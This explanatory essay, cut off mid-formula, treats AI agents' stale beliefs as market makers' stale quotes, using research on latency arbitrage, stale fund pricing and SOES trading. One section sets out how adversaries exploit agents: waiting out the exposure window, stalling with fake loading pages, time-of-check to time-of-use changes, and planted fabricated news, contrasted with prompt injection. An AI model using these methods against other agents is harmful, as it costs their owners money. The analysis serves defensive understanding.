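# How adversaries exploit the gap between world events and an AI system's updated beliefs

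## What does it mean to exploit an outdated belief?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, filling in forms, and placing orders. Each action relies on information the agent gathered earlier, which may now be outdated. Suppose a company uses an agent to buy steel. At nine in the morning, the agent finds that the market price is $100 a unit and sends a supplier an offer to buy at that price, open until evening. At three in the afternoon, the supplier checks the market. If the price has risen to $110, the supplier ignores the offer and sells elsewhere. If it has fallen to $90, the supplier accepts, and the company pays $10 a unit more than it needed to.

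The agent held a stale belief, meaning one that was correct at first but that a change in the world has since made wrong. The agent made no mistake at nine o'clock, and the supplier has not lied or broken into anything. "Belief" here means only the information on which an agent's actions depend, whether or not a language model believes things in some fuller sense. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Let v(a, s) be 1 if action a is valid on screen s, and 0 if it is not. An agent sees screen o and chooses action a, but by the time it acts the screen is s. The action is stale when v(a, o) > v(a, s), which means it would have worked on the screen the agent saw but fails on the current one. The definition excludes cases where the agent misread the original screen.

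### Three conditions

The loss in the steel example needs three things at once:

1. The agent has committed itself to act on its belief. Its offer stands until evening, and it does not look at the price again.
2. The world changes after the agent's last look.
3. Someone else learns of the change sooner and can choose whether to deal.

The first two depend on the exposure window, the time between the observation that a belief is based on and the moment an action based on that belief takes effect. In the example, it is six hours. An agent that rechecked the price every minute and withdrew its offer when the market moved would have a window of about a minute, and prices rarely fall 10% in a minute.

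The third condition is easier to overlook. Suppose a contract obliges the supplier to sell at the agent's morning price every day, and the price is as likely to rise by $10 later in the day as to fall by $10. The agent overpays on some days and underpays on others, and over a year the errors roughly cancel. If the supplier can refuse to sell, it will sell only on the days when the agent overpays. If e is the amount by which the offer exceeds the current price, the average of e is still zero over all days, but it is $10 over the days on which a deal happens.

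Better-informed parties tend to deal with an agent mainly when the deal is bad for it, which economists call adverse selection. As a result, the agent's accuracy across all the beliefs it forms can be a very poor predictor of its losses.

### Why people and models miss it

*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) works through a 1985 problem by William Samuelson and Max Bazerman that isolates the effect. You want to buy a company. Its shares are worth between $0 and $100 to the present owners, with every value equally likely, and they are worth 50 percent more to you than to the owners. Only the owners know the value. You name one price, and they accept if it is at least what the shares are worth to them.

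Every positive bid loses money on average, even though every possible sale would put the company with someone who values it more. The owners accept a bid of $60 only if the shares are worth $60 or less to them. Such shares are worth an average of $30 to the owners and $45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses an average of $15 when the bid is accepted. In general, an accepted bid of B brings in 3B/4 on average. Most people instead reason that the shares are worth $50 on average to the owners and $75 to the buyer, so a bid somewhere in between should make money. Over 90 percent of the subjects bid a positive amount, and a majority bid between $50 and $75. Practice barely helped. In a later experiment that Thaler describes, 69 business students played 20 rounds for money, with feedback after each one, and only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

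Buyers seem to make this mistake because they don't ask what the other side's acceptance reveals. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses a variant in which ignoring selection would push a buyer to bid too much in one treatment (3.56, where the best bid is 3.00) and too little in another (0.81, where the best bid is 1.00). Subjects erred in both directions, and by even more than predicted, which counts against optimism about the company as the explanation.

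Being cautious on average doesn't protect bidders either. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) had students bid on jars worth $8 each. The students' guesses at a jar's value averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. An auction gives the jar to whoever overestimates its value most, even without an informed seller.

Language models have made the same mistake. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), models bid for an object worth the same unknown amount to all of them. Winners who paid their own bid lost money on average in every version of the auction. Winners who paid the second-highest bid made a profit with four bidders but clearly lost money with six or more. Newer models may well reason better about this, but there are no grounds for assuming that an agent will correct for selection unprompted.

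### Makers, takers and quotes

Adverse selection is a long-standing problem in financial markets, and their vocabulary is useful here. A maker posts a price, called a quote, at which others may trade, and a taker accepts it. A professional market maker usually posts two quotes, a bid and an ask. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Spread* (2002) defines the bid as the highest price the market maker will pay for a share and the ask as the lowest price at which it will sell one. The spread is the difference between the two. A maker who quotes 98 and 102 for a share worth 100 earns 2, half the spread, on each ordinary trade.

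Makers set a spread partly to cover their costs, but Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that a spread would exist even if the maker had no costs and competition drove its profit to zero. In a simplified version of their argument, a share is worth either 90 or 110, with equal probability. A fraction p of customers know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. When a customer wants to buy, the maker should take that as a weak sign that the share is worth 110, which raises its expected value to 100 + 10p. That is the lowest ask at which the maker breaks even, and by the same reasoning the highest bid is 100 − 10p. If one customer in five is informed, the quotes are 98 and 102. The maker's earnings from uninformed customers cover its losses to informed ones. In the full model, informed customers can become so numerous, or so well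 informed, that no pair of prices breaks even and trading stops.

The steel-buying agent is a maker in this sense because it posted a price and let someone else decide whether to trade. The price it posted was its best estimate of the market price, with no margin to cover the times when the supplier has better information.

The seller in the company problem has private knowledge, whereas anyone could have looked up the afternoon price of steel, but this difference doesn't matter to the loser. Glosten and Milgrom remark that their informed traders might simply be good at processing public information. On modern exchanges the advantage is often speed alone. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) describes latency arbitrage as fast traders acting on public information against quotes that slower traders have not yet updated. Picking off a single outdated quote is called sniping,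 and NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021) estimates that such races add up to about $5 billion a year worldwide.

An agent can also lose money as a taker, when it accepts offers that others post. If it still thinks steel costs $100 when the market is at $90, a supplier can post an offer at $97 and the agent will accept it, believing it to be a bargain. In this case, the supplier chooses what to post and when.

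### Where an agent's beliefs come from

No agent sees the world directly. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent as holding a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world based on everything the agent has observed and done. An agent built on a language model gets the information for its belief state through several routes, each with its own delay.

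Training is the slowest way to update an AI system's beliefs. Developers train a model on text collected up to some date, the knowledge cutoff, after which the training data contain little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives that model a cutoff of April 30, 2026. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives its launch date as September 8, so the model's built-in knowledge was more than four months old at launch. AWS also promises to keep the model available until at least September 2027, when that knowledge will be over sixteen months old. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for all four of its latest models. The cutoff can be abrupt. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked five recent models, without any search tool, about roughly 20 dated events of 2026, and every model answered "unknown" to all of them.

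The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when it receives a question and gives them to the model as evidence. This shortens the delay from months to something like hours or days. The remaining delay, called the retrieval lag, exists because someone still has to notice a change, write it up and publish it, and a search service has to pick up the new page. The lag varies a great deal by subject. A stock price may reach a data feed at once, while a supplier's old price list can stay in a search index long after the supplier has replaced it.

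An agent can also make tool calls, which are requests to another program, such as a price lookup or a web browser. It works in a loop, in which it observes, reasons, acts and then observes again. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, a 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quotes a definition of agents as "models using tools in a loop" and compares the loop to one that US Air Force colonel John Boyd described for fighter pilots. In Boyd's phrase, a pilot got inside an opponent's loop by acting on current data while the opponent was still working through the previous round.

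Each turn of the loop takes time, mostly because the model has to reason. Wenpeng Xu's *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between looking at the screen and acting on it, across ten desktop tasks, and Su and colleagues cite about 4 to 15 seconds for Android phones. Systems in which several models exchange messages are slower. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), the most widely used framework for trading with language models takes over four minutes per decision. High-frequency traders react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

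The exposure window starts at the oldest observation that the action depends on. An agent that thinks for six seconds about yesterday's article has a window of a day. Long tasks lengthen the window. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page describes a model that can work on a problem for days, and a price it noted in the first hour may still affect its decisions on the third day.

### Four things an adversary can do with the gap

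The simplest method is to wait for the agent's belief to become outdated. The steel supplier did this, as does anyone who trades against a stale quote before it is updated. Waiting requires no contact with the agent beyond an ordinary deal, and an outside observer may be unable to distinguish it from ordinary business.

An adversary can also lengthen the gap. A supplier might answer each offer with another question, so that the agent is still relying on its morning price in the afternoon. A website operator might show the agent a fake loading page. Su and colleagues list such pages among the disturbances that have sharply reduced agents' success, though the work they cite for this concerns robustness and does not show anyone profiting from the delay.

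An adversary can also change the world during the gap instead of waiting for it to change by chance. Programmers call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program uses it as if it had not changed. Web pages give adversaries many opportunities to do this because, as *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out, a browsing agent cannot check a page and act on it in a single step.

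Finally, an adversary can fill the gap with false news. Zhang and Stadie study an attacker who knows only the question a forecasting system will face, and who publishes an invented news article for the system to find. The resulting belief is not strictly outdated, because it was never correct. But the gap still matters, because the model was trained before the supposed event and has no knowledge of its own to check the story against.

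These attacks differ from prompt injection, the attack on AI agents that gets the most attention. Prompt injection hides instructions to the agent in material it was only supposed to read, such as a web page containing a hidden order to forward the user's passwords. It works because a language model takes in trusted instructions and untrusted text in the same form and can confuse the two. An agent that falls for it does the attacker's task instead of its owner's. The steel-buying agent did what its owner asked, and so does a forecaster that reads a false article, which in Zhang and Stadie's design contains no instructions to the model. A perfect filter for hidden instructions would stop neither attack. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) reports that in one test on a simulated trading agent, fabricated news succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for attacks on the agent's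 control channel.

A faster agent gives adversaries less time to wait or tamper, but speed doesn't protect it against false news. The Schneier on Security essay argues that a faster loop can even be a weakness because it leaves less time to verify anything.

### How far the comparison with markets goes

Applying evidence from markets to AI agents is an argument from analogy. The analogy has some support among people who build trading agents. *Agentic Trading* (2026) applies the economists' reasoning about speed directly to language models, and treats a trade as invalid if the model takes longer to compute it than the opportunity lasts. But the analogy is easier to support for trading agents, because they operate in actual markets. Most agents do other things, and only experiments on agents can show whether the analogy holds for them.

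An AI agent's outdated beliefs are likely to be harder to manage than a market maker's outdated quotes. A quote is a single number, and an exchange's records show when it went out of date and who took advantage. An agent may believe that a piece of software is safe to install, or that the button on the left still says "cancel", and often nobody logs when such a belief becomes false. A market maker also gets its prices from feeds that its counterparties do not write, whereas an agent on the web may be reading its counterparty's own pages. Finally, a market maker can recover its losses through the spread, because it trades all day with customers who mostly know no more than it does. An agent that buys steel once a month from a supplier who always checks the market first has no less-informed counterparties from whom to recover its losses.

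## How do fast traders profit from stale prices?

### A quote is a free option

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to trade at a fixed price up to some date. Investors pay for call options, which are rights to buy, and put options, which are rights to sell. Copeland and Galai (1983), in *Information Effects on the Bid-Ask Spread*, pointed out that a market maker gives away the same rights for free. Its offer to sell a share at 102 is in effect a call option at 102, and its offer to buy at 98 is a put option at 98. If good news raises the share's value to 105 before the maker updates its quotes, the first trader to act on the news buys at 102 and gains 3. If there is no news, the trader doesn't trade and loses nothing.

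The maker can withdraw a quote at any time, so the option lasts only as long as the maker takes to notice the news and cancel, a period called the maker's exposure window. An option is worth more if it lasts longer or if the underlying price varies more. Copeland and Galai accordingly find that spreads should be wider for shares with more variable returns and narrower in more active markets. In their model, the maker chooses the spread that maximizes its expected earnings from other traders minus its expected losses to informed ones.

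The steel-buying agent wrote a put option too, giving its supplier the right to sell at $100 until evening without charging for it. With a $10 rise and a $10 fall equally likely, that right was worth $5 a unit at nine in the morning, because it would pay $10 half the time and nothing otherwise.

### Why the maker loses to news that everyone has

In Copeland and Galai's model, a market maker loses money to traders who have information it lacks. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) shows that the market maker still loses money to other traders even when none of them has information it lacks.

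In their model, a share's value follows a public signal, such as the price of a closely related asset, and the signal jumps at random moments. N trading firms watch the signal with equally fast equipment. Investors who know nothing about the share's value arrive at random to buy or sell one share each. The firms don't mind risk, and they can always sell a share for what it is worth. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) describes these assumptions as a deliberate best case for makers. Nobody has private information and holding shares costs nothing, so competition ought to push the spread to zero.

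It doesn't, because of what happens when the signal jumps. Suppose there are five firms, and one of them is the maker.

1. The share is worth $100.00. The maker offers to buy at $99.99 and to sell at $100.01.
2. Public news raises the value to $100.11, and all five firms see it at the same instant.
3. The maker sends the exchange a message to cancel its offer to sell. The other four firms send orders to buy at $100.01.
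4. The exchange handles the five messages one at a time, in the order in which they arrive. Unless the cancellation comes first, one of the four buys for $100.01 a share that is worth $100.11.

The firms are equally fast, so each message has a one in five chance of arriving first, and the maker loses the race four times out of five. With N firms, it loses with probability (N − 1)/N. No firm is slow or badly informed. The maker usually loses because its message has to arrive before all four of the snipers' messages.

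Budish and colleagues blame the continuous limit order book, the system most exchanges use. It treats time as infinitely divisible, so however close together two messages arrive, one always counts as first and wins. They would replace it with auctions at short, regular intervals.

### What the spread has to cover

A maker that loses four races out of five needs some other income, and it gets this from the spread. Let i be the number of investors who arrive per hour, j the number of jumps per hour, h the half-spread, and J the size of a jump. The spread settles where

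i × h = j × P(J > h) × E(J − h | J > h)

The left side is what investors pay per hour. The right side is what sniping is worth per hour, which is the rate of jumps times the probability that a jump exceeds the half-spread times the average excess when it does. Sniping isn't profitable when a jump is smaller than the half-spread, because the sniper would pay more for the share than its new value.

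Suppose ten investors arrive for every jump and every jump is 11 cents. If the half-spread is 1 cent, the investors pay a total of 10 cents per jump. A successful sniper gains 11 cents minus the 1-cent half-spread, also 10 cents, so the two amounts balance. If the half-spread were half a cent, investors would pay only 5 cents per jump, against a possible loss of 10.5 cents.

The maker cancels in time in one race out of five, so it loses an average of 8 cents per jump and keeps 2 cents of its earnings. Competition doesn't take those 2 cents away because each sniper also wins one race in five and makes an average of 2 cents per jump. A maker that earned less than that would stop posting quotes and start sniping other traders' quotes.

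*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) extends the model to include a market maker that is too slow to win any races. In the example, this maker takes in 10 cents and loses 10 cents per jump, so it breaks even at the same spread that the fast firms charge. This is mildly encouraging for AI agents, which will always be slow by exchange standards, because a slow maker can survive if it charges a suitable spread and gets its share of ordinary customers.

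The half-spread depends heavily on the second of those conditions. If every jump has the same size J and n investors arrive per jump, the formula simplifies to h = J/(n + 1). With 11-cent jumps, the half-spread is 1 cent for ten investors per jump and 5.5 cents for one. With no ordinary investors, it is the full 11 cents, and sniping is no longer profitable. The steel-buying agent is in this last position, so it can protect itself only by bidding so low that the supplier would never gain from accepting a stale offer.

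The formula doesn't include speed. If all five firms buy equipment that is twice as fast, their messages still arrive together and the spread doesn't change. But a single firm that is slightly faster than the rest wins every race, so each firm has a reason to keep spending. The Richmond Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, explains in its summary of the model that some firms buy speed to snipe and others to avoid being sniped. New firms enter until the cost of speed uses up the profit. If staying competitive costs each firm 2 cents per jump, the market in the example can support five firms, which together spend the 10 cents that investors pay.

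Real firms spend heavily on speed. Budish recounts that in 2010 Spread Networks invested $300 million in a fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago. The cable cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but faster links soon made it obsolete.

### Information does not have to be private

Economists have long accepted that a trader can profit from knowing something that others don't. But according to the efficient markets hypothesis, which Eugene Fama set out in 1970, prices should already reflect public news. Budish argues that sniping violates this hypothesis, and that the way exchanges handle messages makes the violation possible. Snipers profit by trading in the short time before a posted price reflects the news.

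The break-even condition can cover private news as well. Aquilina and colleagues simply add the rate of private jumps to the rate of public ones:

i × h = (j public + j private) × L(h)

L(h) is the maker's expected loss per jump at half-spread h. The public term exists only because of the race, but the private term reflects the problem Glosten and Milgrom studied and would remain even if an exchange changed how it orders messages.

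Public signals that make quotes stale are common in financial markets. The best-studied example involves S&P 500 futures, which trade in Chicago, and a fund that holds the same 500 shares and trades on the stock market. Over a day or an hour the two prices move together almost perfectly, but within a quarter of a second the futures price can move before the fund's, leaving the fund's quotes stale. Budish and colleagues valued this trade at about $75 million a year, using data from 2005 to 2011. Budish says the race to trade faster did not eliminate the opportunity during those years. Similar races take place between gold futures and gold funds, between government bonds of slightly different maturities, and between venues that trade the same share. An American share can trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, and when its price moves on one of them, the quotes on all the others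 may be out of date.

### Counting the losers

The $75 million estimate covers one pair of assets. Measuring all the sniping on an exchange is harder because the usual source, order book data, lists only completed trades and quotes that were posted or cancelled. Failed attempts to trade or cancel don't change the order book, so the data omit them. If four firms try to hit a stale quote and one succeeds, the data show one ordinary trade, but not the three firms that came too late or a maker whose cancellation arrived after the trade.

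Aquilina and colleagues got around this by using the messages themselves. When a firm's attempt fails, the exchange sends it a reply saying so. For example, a maker may learn that it was too late to cancel. A sniper typically sends an "immediate-or-cancel" order, which the exchange must fill at once or drop, and if the attempt fails it gets a notice that the order has expired. Britain's financial regulator, where O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to obtain all such messages from the London Stock Exchange for the large companies in the FTSE 350 index. The sample covers 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015 and contains about 2.2 billion messages.

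The study counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price and on the same side, at least one of them was trying to trade rather than cancel, and some succeeded while others failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. This time limit varied with the exchange's response time, averaging about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never exceeding 500.

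Coincidence would explain few of these races. If messages arrived at random, a typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, would have one or two pairs of relevant messages within 200 microseconds of each other per day. The actual number of races was 537 per day, or about one a minute.

The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, but many margins were longer, so the median was 46 microseconds and the average 79. The margins were so small that in about 4 percent of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of random delays inside the exchange's computers. For an average FTSE 100 share, all of a day's races together lasted 0.043 seconds but accounted for about 22 percent of the day's trading volume.

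Six firms won 82 percent of the races and accounted for about 85 percent of the losses, which fits the model's assumption that a few equally matched firms compete and each race is decided partly by luck. Snipers won about 90 percent of races, and makers who cancelled in time won the other 10 percent. Makers did even worse than the five-firm example would suggest, partly because many of them weren't really competing. Firms outside the top six posted 58 percent of the quotes that snipers hit, by value, but did only about 20 percent of the sniping.

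When their own quotes were at stake, these slower firms tried to cancel during the race only about 8 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the top six firms. The researchers' best guess is that by the time a slower firm worked out that its quote was stale, the exchange had already notified it of the trade. An AI agent that needs several seconds to reason would always be too late to cancel.

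Being fast helped makers only a little. When snipers hit their quotes, makers in the top six lost 0.0170% of the value traded, compared with 0.0193% for other makers. Outside races, both groups made a small profit on their quotes.

An average race was worth about £2, or roughly half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a share's price can move). About a fifth of races appeared to be unprofitable for snipers one second later. Total race profits were 0.42 basis points of all trading, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percent. In the model, the cost falls on trading outside races, and as a share of that trading the profits were 0.53 basis points, or £53,400 on every £1 billion of trades. This is a sizeable share of the spread that investors paid, which was only about 3 basis points. Removing the races would make trading an estimated 17 percent cheaper for investors.

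These results depend on how close together messages must be to count as a race. A longer window includes slower firms that may still have been competing for the same quote, but it is also more likely to include traders who were responding to something else.

| Maximum gap between messages | Share of trading volume in races | Race profits (basis points of all trading) | Estimated saving for investors without races |
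|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Main estimate (about 200 microseconds on average) | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

Industry contacts and regulators consulted for the study thought that a 3-millisecond window would capture most races that include moderately fast firms. The main estimate may well be too low, although the correct window can't be determined from the data.

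### From one exchange to $5 billion a year

The worldwide figure of $5 billion a year that NBER reports is an extrapolation from this one London sample. It takes two steps.

Aquilina and colleagues found that race profits rose with trading volume across the 43 days, at a fairly constant rate of about 42 pence for every £10,000 traded. Volume alone explained 81 percent of the variation between days. They applied that rate to the trading volume that stock exchanges around the world reported for 2018 and estimated race profits of $4.8 billion. An estimate that also accounts for how much prices moved is $4.7 billion. The narrowest and widest definitions of a race give $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy and volatile, the estimate that includes price movements is $7.0 billion.

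The weak point of the $4.8 billion estimate is its assumption that every exchange loses the same proportion as London did. Less than 3 percent of the total comes from the London Stock Exchange's own group, while nearly 60 percent comes from three American exchange groups whose messages the study did not examine. American trading is spread over many more venues, which gives quotes more chances to go stale, so the true proportion there could be higher. The study acknowledges that it does not adjust for such differences and aims to give a sense of scale.

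Other gaps in the data could push the estimate up or down. Some exchanges' volume figures inflate the total by including opening and closing auctions, in which nobody can race. The figures also omit futures, currencies, bonds, options and private trading venues, where stale prices also occur. The underlying messages are from 2015, and firms have since bought faster equipment. The model predicts that this shouldn't change the total much, but the London data can't test that prediction. "Billions of dollars a year" seems a safe reading of the evidence, but the specific figure of $5 billion deserves less weight than it usually gets.

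### Do investors gain from fast trading?

Aquilina and colleagues open their paper by quoting the writer Michael Lewis, who calls the market "rigged", and the head of a lobby group for high-frequency traders, who calls widespread latency arbitrage "a myth".

Defenders of fast trading have a reasonable case. Many fast firms are makers themselves, and a maker that can cancel quickly can quote a narrower spread. It can also buy from a seller who arrives now and sell to a buyer who arrives a minute later. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) reviews the research on both sides and cites two studies that support the benefits. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found in 2014 that high-frequency traders tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors, which helps prices reach the right level. Carrion found in 2013 that prices absorb market-wide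 news more quickly on days when these traders are more active. Critics of the arms race also acknowledge that the cost of trading shares fell considerably as computers replaced people on trading floors.

The critics reply that most of this fall took place between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Computers could therefore have made trading much cheaper even if that competition contributed nothing.

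The evidence on price discovery is also less decisive than it looks. A sniper who pays 102 for a share that has just become worth 105 is trading in the direction of a lasting price change. A study that measures all high-frequency trading together will count that purchase as a contribution to accurate prices, without counting the maker's loss as a cost. Brogaard and his co-authors also calculated high-frequency firms' earnings but, as Aquilina and colleagues note, did not estimate how much came from latency arbitrage. Even if sniping does correct prices sooner, it is hard to see who benefits from a correction that arrives ten microseconds early. Budish points out that companies report their earnings about once every 8 billion milliseconds, so a 3-millisecond advantage can't have much to do with what a company is worth.

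The critics' estimate of a 17 percent saving also has a weakness, because it was calculated rather than observed. The calculation divides measured race profits by measured spreads, using a formula from the model. It assumes that competition would pass the whole saving on to investors and that market makers would otherwise behave as before.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating fast trading as a single activity. Among the top six London firms, two posted 31 percent of all the quotes that snipers hit and made most of the successful cancellations. The other four posted only 11 percent, and took about five times as much in races as they provided. Defenders describe benefits that come mainly from market making, while the costs that critics measure come from sniping. A firm can do both, but an exchange could in principle discourage sniping without banning market making. There is fairly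 good evidence that fast market makers help investors, but little evidence that the races themselves help anyone.

Aquilina and colleagues conclude that each side is partly right about how much the races matter. Someone who buys £10,000 of shares loses about 50 pence to the races, which they say ordinary households can ignore when saving for retirement. Large investors lose the same proportion of much larger sums. Most of that money goes to a small number of firms and the businesses that sell them speed, all of which have a strong incentive to keep the system as it is.

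## What happens when prices are updated slowly?

Adversaries of AI agents can have seconds or hours to act, so slow markets are a closer comparison than stock exchanges, where races to trade on an outdated price end in less than a thousandth of a second. When a price stays out of date for seconds or hours, exploiting it takes no special equipment, and a trader may have time to read the news first.

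### Mutual funds that traded at old prices

A mutual fund pools investors' money to buy shares in many companies. US funds typically let investors buy or sell fund shares once a day, at 4 p.m. New York time. The price is the net asset value (NAV), the value of everything the fund owns divided by the number of fund shares. Funds usually calculated it from the last closing price of each holding. For a fund that owned Japanese shares, those prices were 15 hours old by then, because the Tokyo exchange closed at 1 a.m. New York time.

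Good news in New York often meant that Tokyo would open higher, but the fund's price didn't reflect it. Financial Planning's *Cracking the Fair Value Pricing Conundrum* describes a simple way to profit by buying foreign funds just before the close on a day when US shares have risen strongly and selling when US shares have fallen sharply.

The profit came from the fund's other investors. *How scandal may bilk Mom & Pop* (Sahadi, 2003) gives an example from Yale finance professor K. Geert Rouwenhorst about a fund that owns European shares. The arithmetic is the same for a fund that owns Asian shares.

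1. Four investors own one fund share each. The NAV is $10, so the fund owns $40 of European shares.
2. At 2 p.m. on Monday, after European markets have closed, news arrives that will probably raise the value of those shares by 25 percent. The NAV that afternoon is still $10.
3. A trader buys a new fund share for $10. The fund now has $40 of European shares and $10 in cash.
4. On Tuesday the European shares rise to $50. With the cash, the fund is worth $60, or $12 for each of its five shares.
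5. The trader sells for $12 and makes $2. The other four investors have $12 each instead of $12.50.

The trader's cash arrived too late to earn anything, but the trader received a fifth of the gain. In general, if new money increases a fund's size by a fraction x and its holdings then rise by a fraction r, the existing investors lose r × x/(1 + x) of their investment. In a more ordinary case, traders might add 5 percent to a fund before a 1 percent rise. The other investors would lose about 0.05 percent, which few of them would notice, but two such trades a month would cost them about 1.1 percent a year.

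In *Who Cares About Shareholders?*, Zitzewitz (2003) estimated that long-term investors in international funds lost 0.56 percent of their investment a year in 1998–99, and 1.14 percent in 2001, to traders who exploited stale prices. Those traders could earn 35 to 70 percent a year in these funds. They could also earn 10 to 25 percent a year in funds that held small US companies or certain bonds, whose closing prices can come from trades made hours before the close. *Exploiting the Buy-and-Hold Mutual Fund Investor* also finds that the gains from such strategies match the losses of investors who hold their fund shares.

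Sahadi distinguishes this strategy from late trading, an illegal practice in which a favoured customer places an order after 4 p.m. and still gets that day's price.

Funds could have corrected their prices for news that came after foreign markets closed. *Who Cares About Shareholders?* reports that the vast majority chose only partial remedies, despite pressure from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Funds with higher fees and more company insiders on their boards tended to do less to protect their investors. Zitzewitz suggests that a conflict of interest may be the root cause, since the managers who could fix the prices were not the people losing money.

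### When watching the news is expensive

Mutual fund prices went stale because they were set on a fixed daily timetable. Dealers on Nasdaq, an American stock market, could change their quotes at any time, but they still lost money on stale ones.

GAO's *The Effects of SOES on the Nasdaq Market* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes how Nasdaq dealers came to be required to fill small orders automatically. In the mid-1980s Nasdaq introduced the Small Order Execution System (SOES), which automatically filled small customer orders at the best price any dealer was quoting. Participation was voluntary, and many dealers withdrew during the crash of October 1987. Small investors who tried to telephone a dealer often couldn't get through. In 1988 regulators approved a rule requiring dealers in Nasdaq's larger stocks to take part.

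Professional day traders soon became the main users, and by September 1995 they accounted for about 83 percent of the shares traded through the system. Their software alerted them when one dealer's quotes differed from other dealers' quotes. In GAO's example, good news leads most dealers to raise their quotes to $20.25 for buying and $20.50 for selling, but one inattentive dealer is still offering to sell at $20. A day trader buys from that dealer at $20 and sells to another at $20.25. The trader gains $250 on 1,000 shares, the usual maximum order.

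Dealers called these traders "SOES bandits". *The trading profits of SOES bandits* (Harris and Schultz, 1998) found that the bandits averaged only a small profit per trade but traded dozens or hundreds of times a week. They usually bought or sold before most dealers had updated their quotes. They were profitable even though they had less information than the dealers. Harris and Schultz suggest that the bandits had stronger incentives, because they kept their own profits and bore their own losses, whereas the dealers' staff were employees.

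Foucault, Röell and Sandås (1999), in *Imperfect Market-Monitoring and SOES Trading*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on employees being less motivated. In their model, dealers and day traders each decide how closely to watch the news, and the chance of being first to react to an announcement is

own watching effort / total watching effort of everyone in the market

The cost of watching rises with the square of the effort, so watching twice as closely costs four times as much.

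In the simplest case, there is one dealer and one day trader, who find watching equally costly. Suppose the day trader's gain from a stale quote, multiplied by the chance of news, is $1. In equilibrium, both watch equally closely and each is first half the time. The dealer loses an average of 50 cents to the day trader and spends 12.5 cents on watching, for a total of 62.5 cents. If the dealer watched twice as closely, its trading loss would fall to 33 cents, but watching would cost 50 cents and the total would rise to 83 cents. If it stopped watching, it would lose the full dollar. The dealer therefore does best by accepting that its quotes will sometimes be stale.

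An AI agent's owner faces the same choice, because every extra search or price check takes time and costs money. The problem also grows with the number of things to watch. Dealers told GAO that the more stocks they covered, the more likely they were to have stale quotes. Some stopped making markets in certain stocks, partly for this reason.

Dealers could also learn from each other. When one dealer changes a quote, the others can tell that something has happened, and software can easily detect the change. This gives each dealer a reason to leave the harder work of watching for events to its competitors. But day traders can see the same change and use it to find dealers who haven't reacted yet. In the model, one dealer's vigilance can protect the others if they respond faster than day traders, but can expose them if they respond more slowly.

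Nasdaq repeatedly tried to replace automatic execution with systems that would give dealers time to decline an order. Foucault and colleagues show that this protection can widen spreads and slow price correction, because dealers who are safe from day traders have less reason to watch the news or undercut each other.

The evidence on who paid for the day traders' profits is weak. Dealers said day trading forced them to widen their spreads, while day-trading firms said it kept dealers' prices accurate. Foucault and colleagues did not find wider spreads in stocks with more SOES trading, which contradicts their model. The published version, *Market Making with Costly Monitoring* (2003), finds that day traders prefer stocks with small spreads, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. GAO reviewed several other studies and concluded that they had not isolated the effects of SOES from those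 of other rule changes. There is clearer evidence that the day traders' advantage shrank as dealers automated their monitoring.

### How losses grow with the exposure window

Cryptocurrency markets let us measure the cost of delay more precisely. Some of them use an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of two tokens and calculates a price from the amounts in the pool. The price changes only when someone trades with the pool. On the Ethereum blockchain, trades take effect in batches called blocks, about twelve seconds apart. If the price moves elsewhere in the meantime, the program cannot withdraw its quote, and the next trader can still get the old price.

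To see how much the length of this window matters, suppose a price moves by a random amount each second, with no tendency to rise or fall, and that each move is independent of earlier ones. Let σ be the standard deviation of a one-second move, which is a measure of its typical size. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, adds up over independent moves. Over h seconds the variance is h × σ², so the standard deviation is σ√h. If the moves follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the average size of the total move Z, ignoring its direction, is

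E|Z| = σ × √(2h/π) ≈ 0.8 × σ√h

A maker with no spread would lose this much on average to each informed order. The loss grows more slowly than the window because upward and downward price moves partly cancel out, so a window four times as long only doubles the loss. If steel prices behaved this way, an agent that checked the price every minute instead of leaving an offer open for six hours would shorten its window by a factor of 360 and cut its average loss per stale deal by a factor of about 19.

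The spread that a maker must charge grows at the same rate. Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, write the break-even condition as

(1 − θ) × s = θ × A(s)

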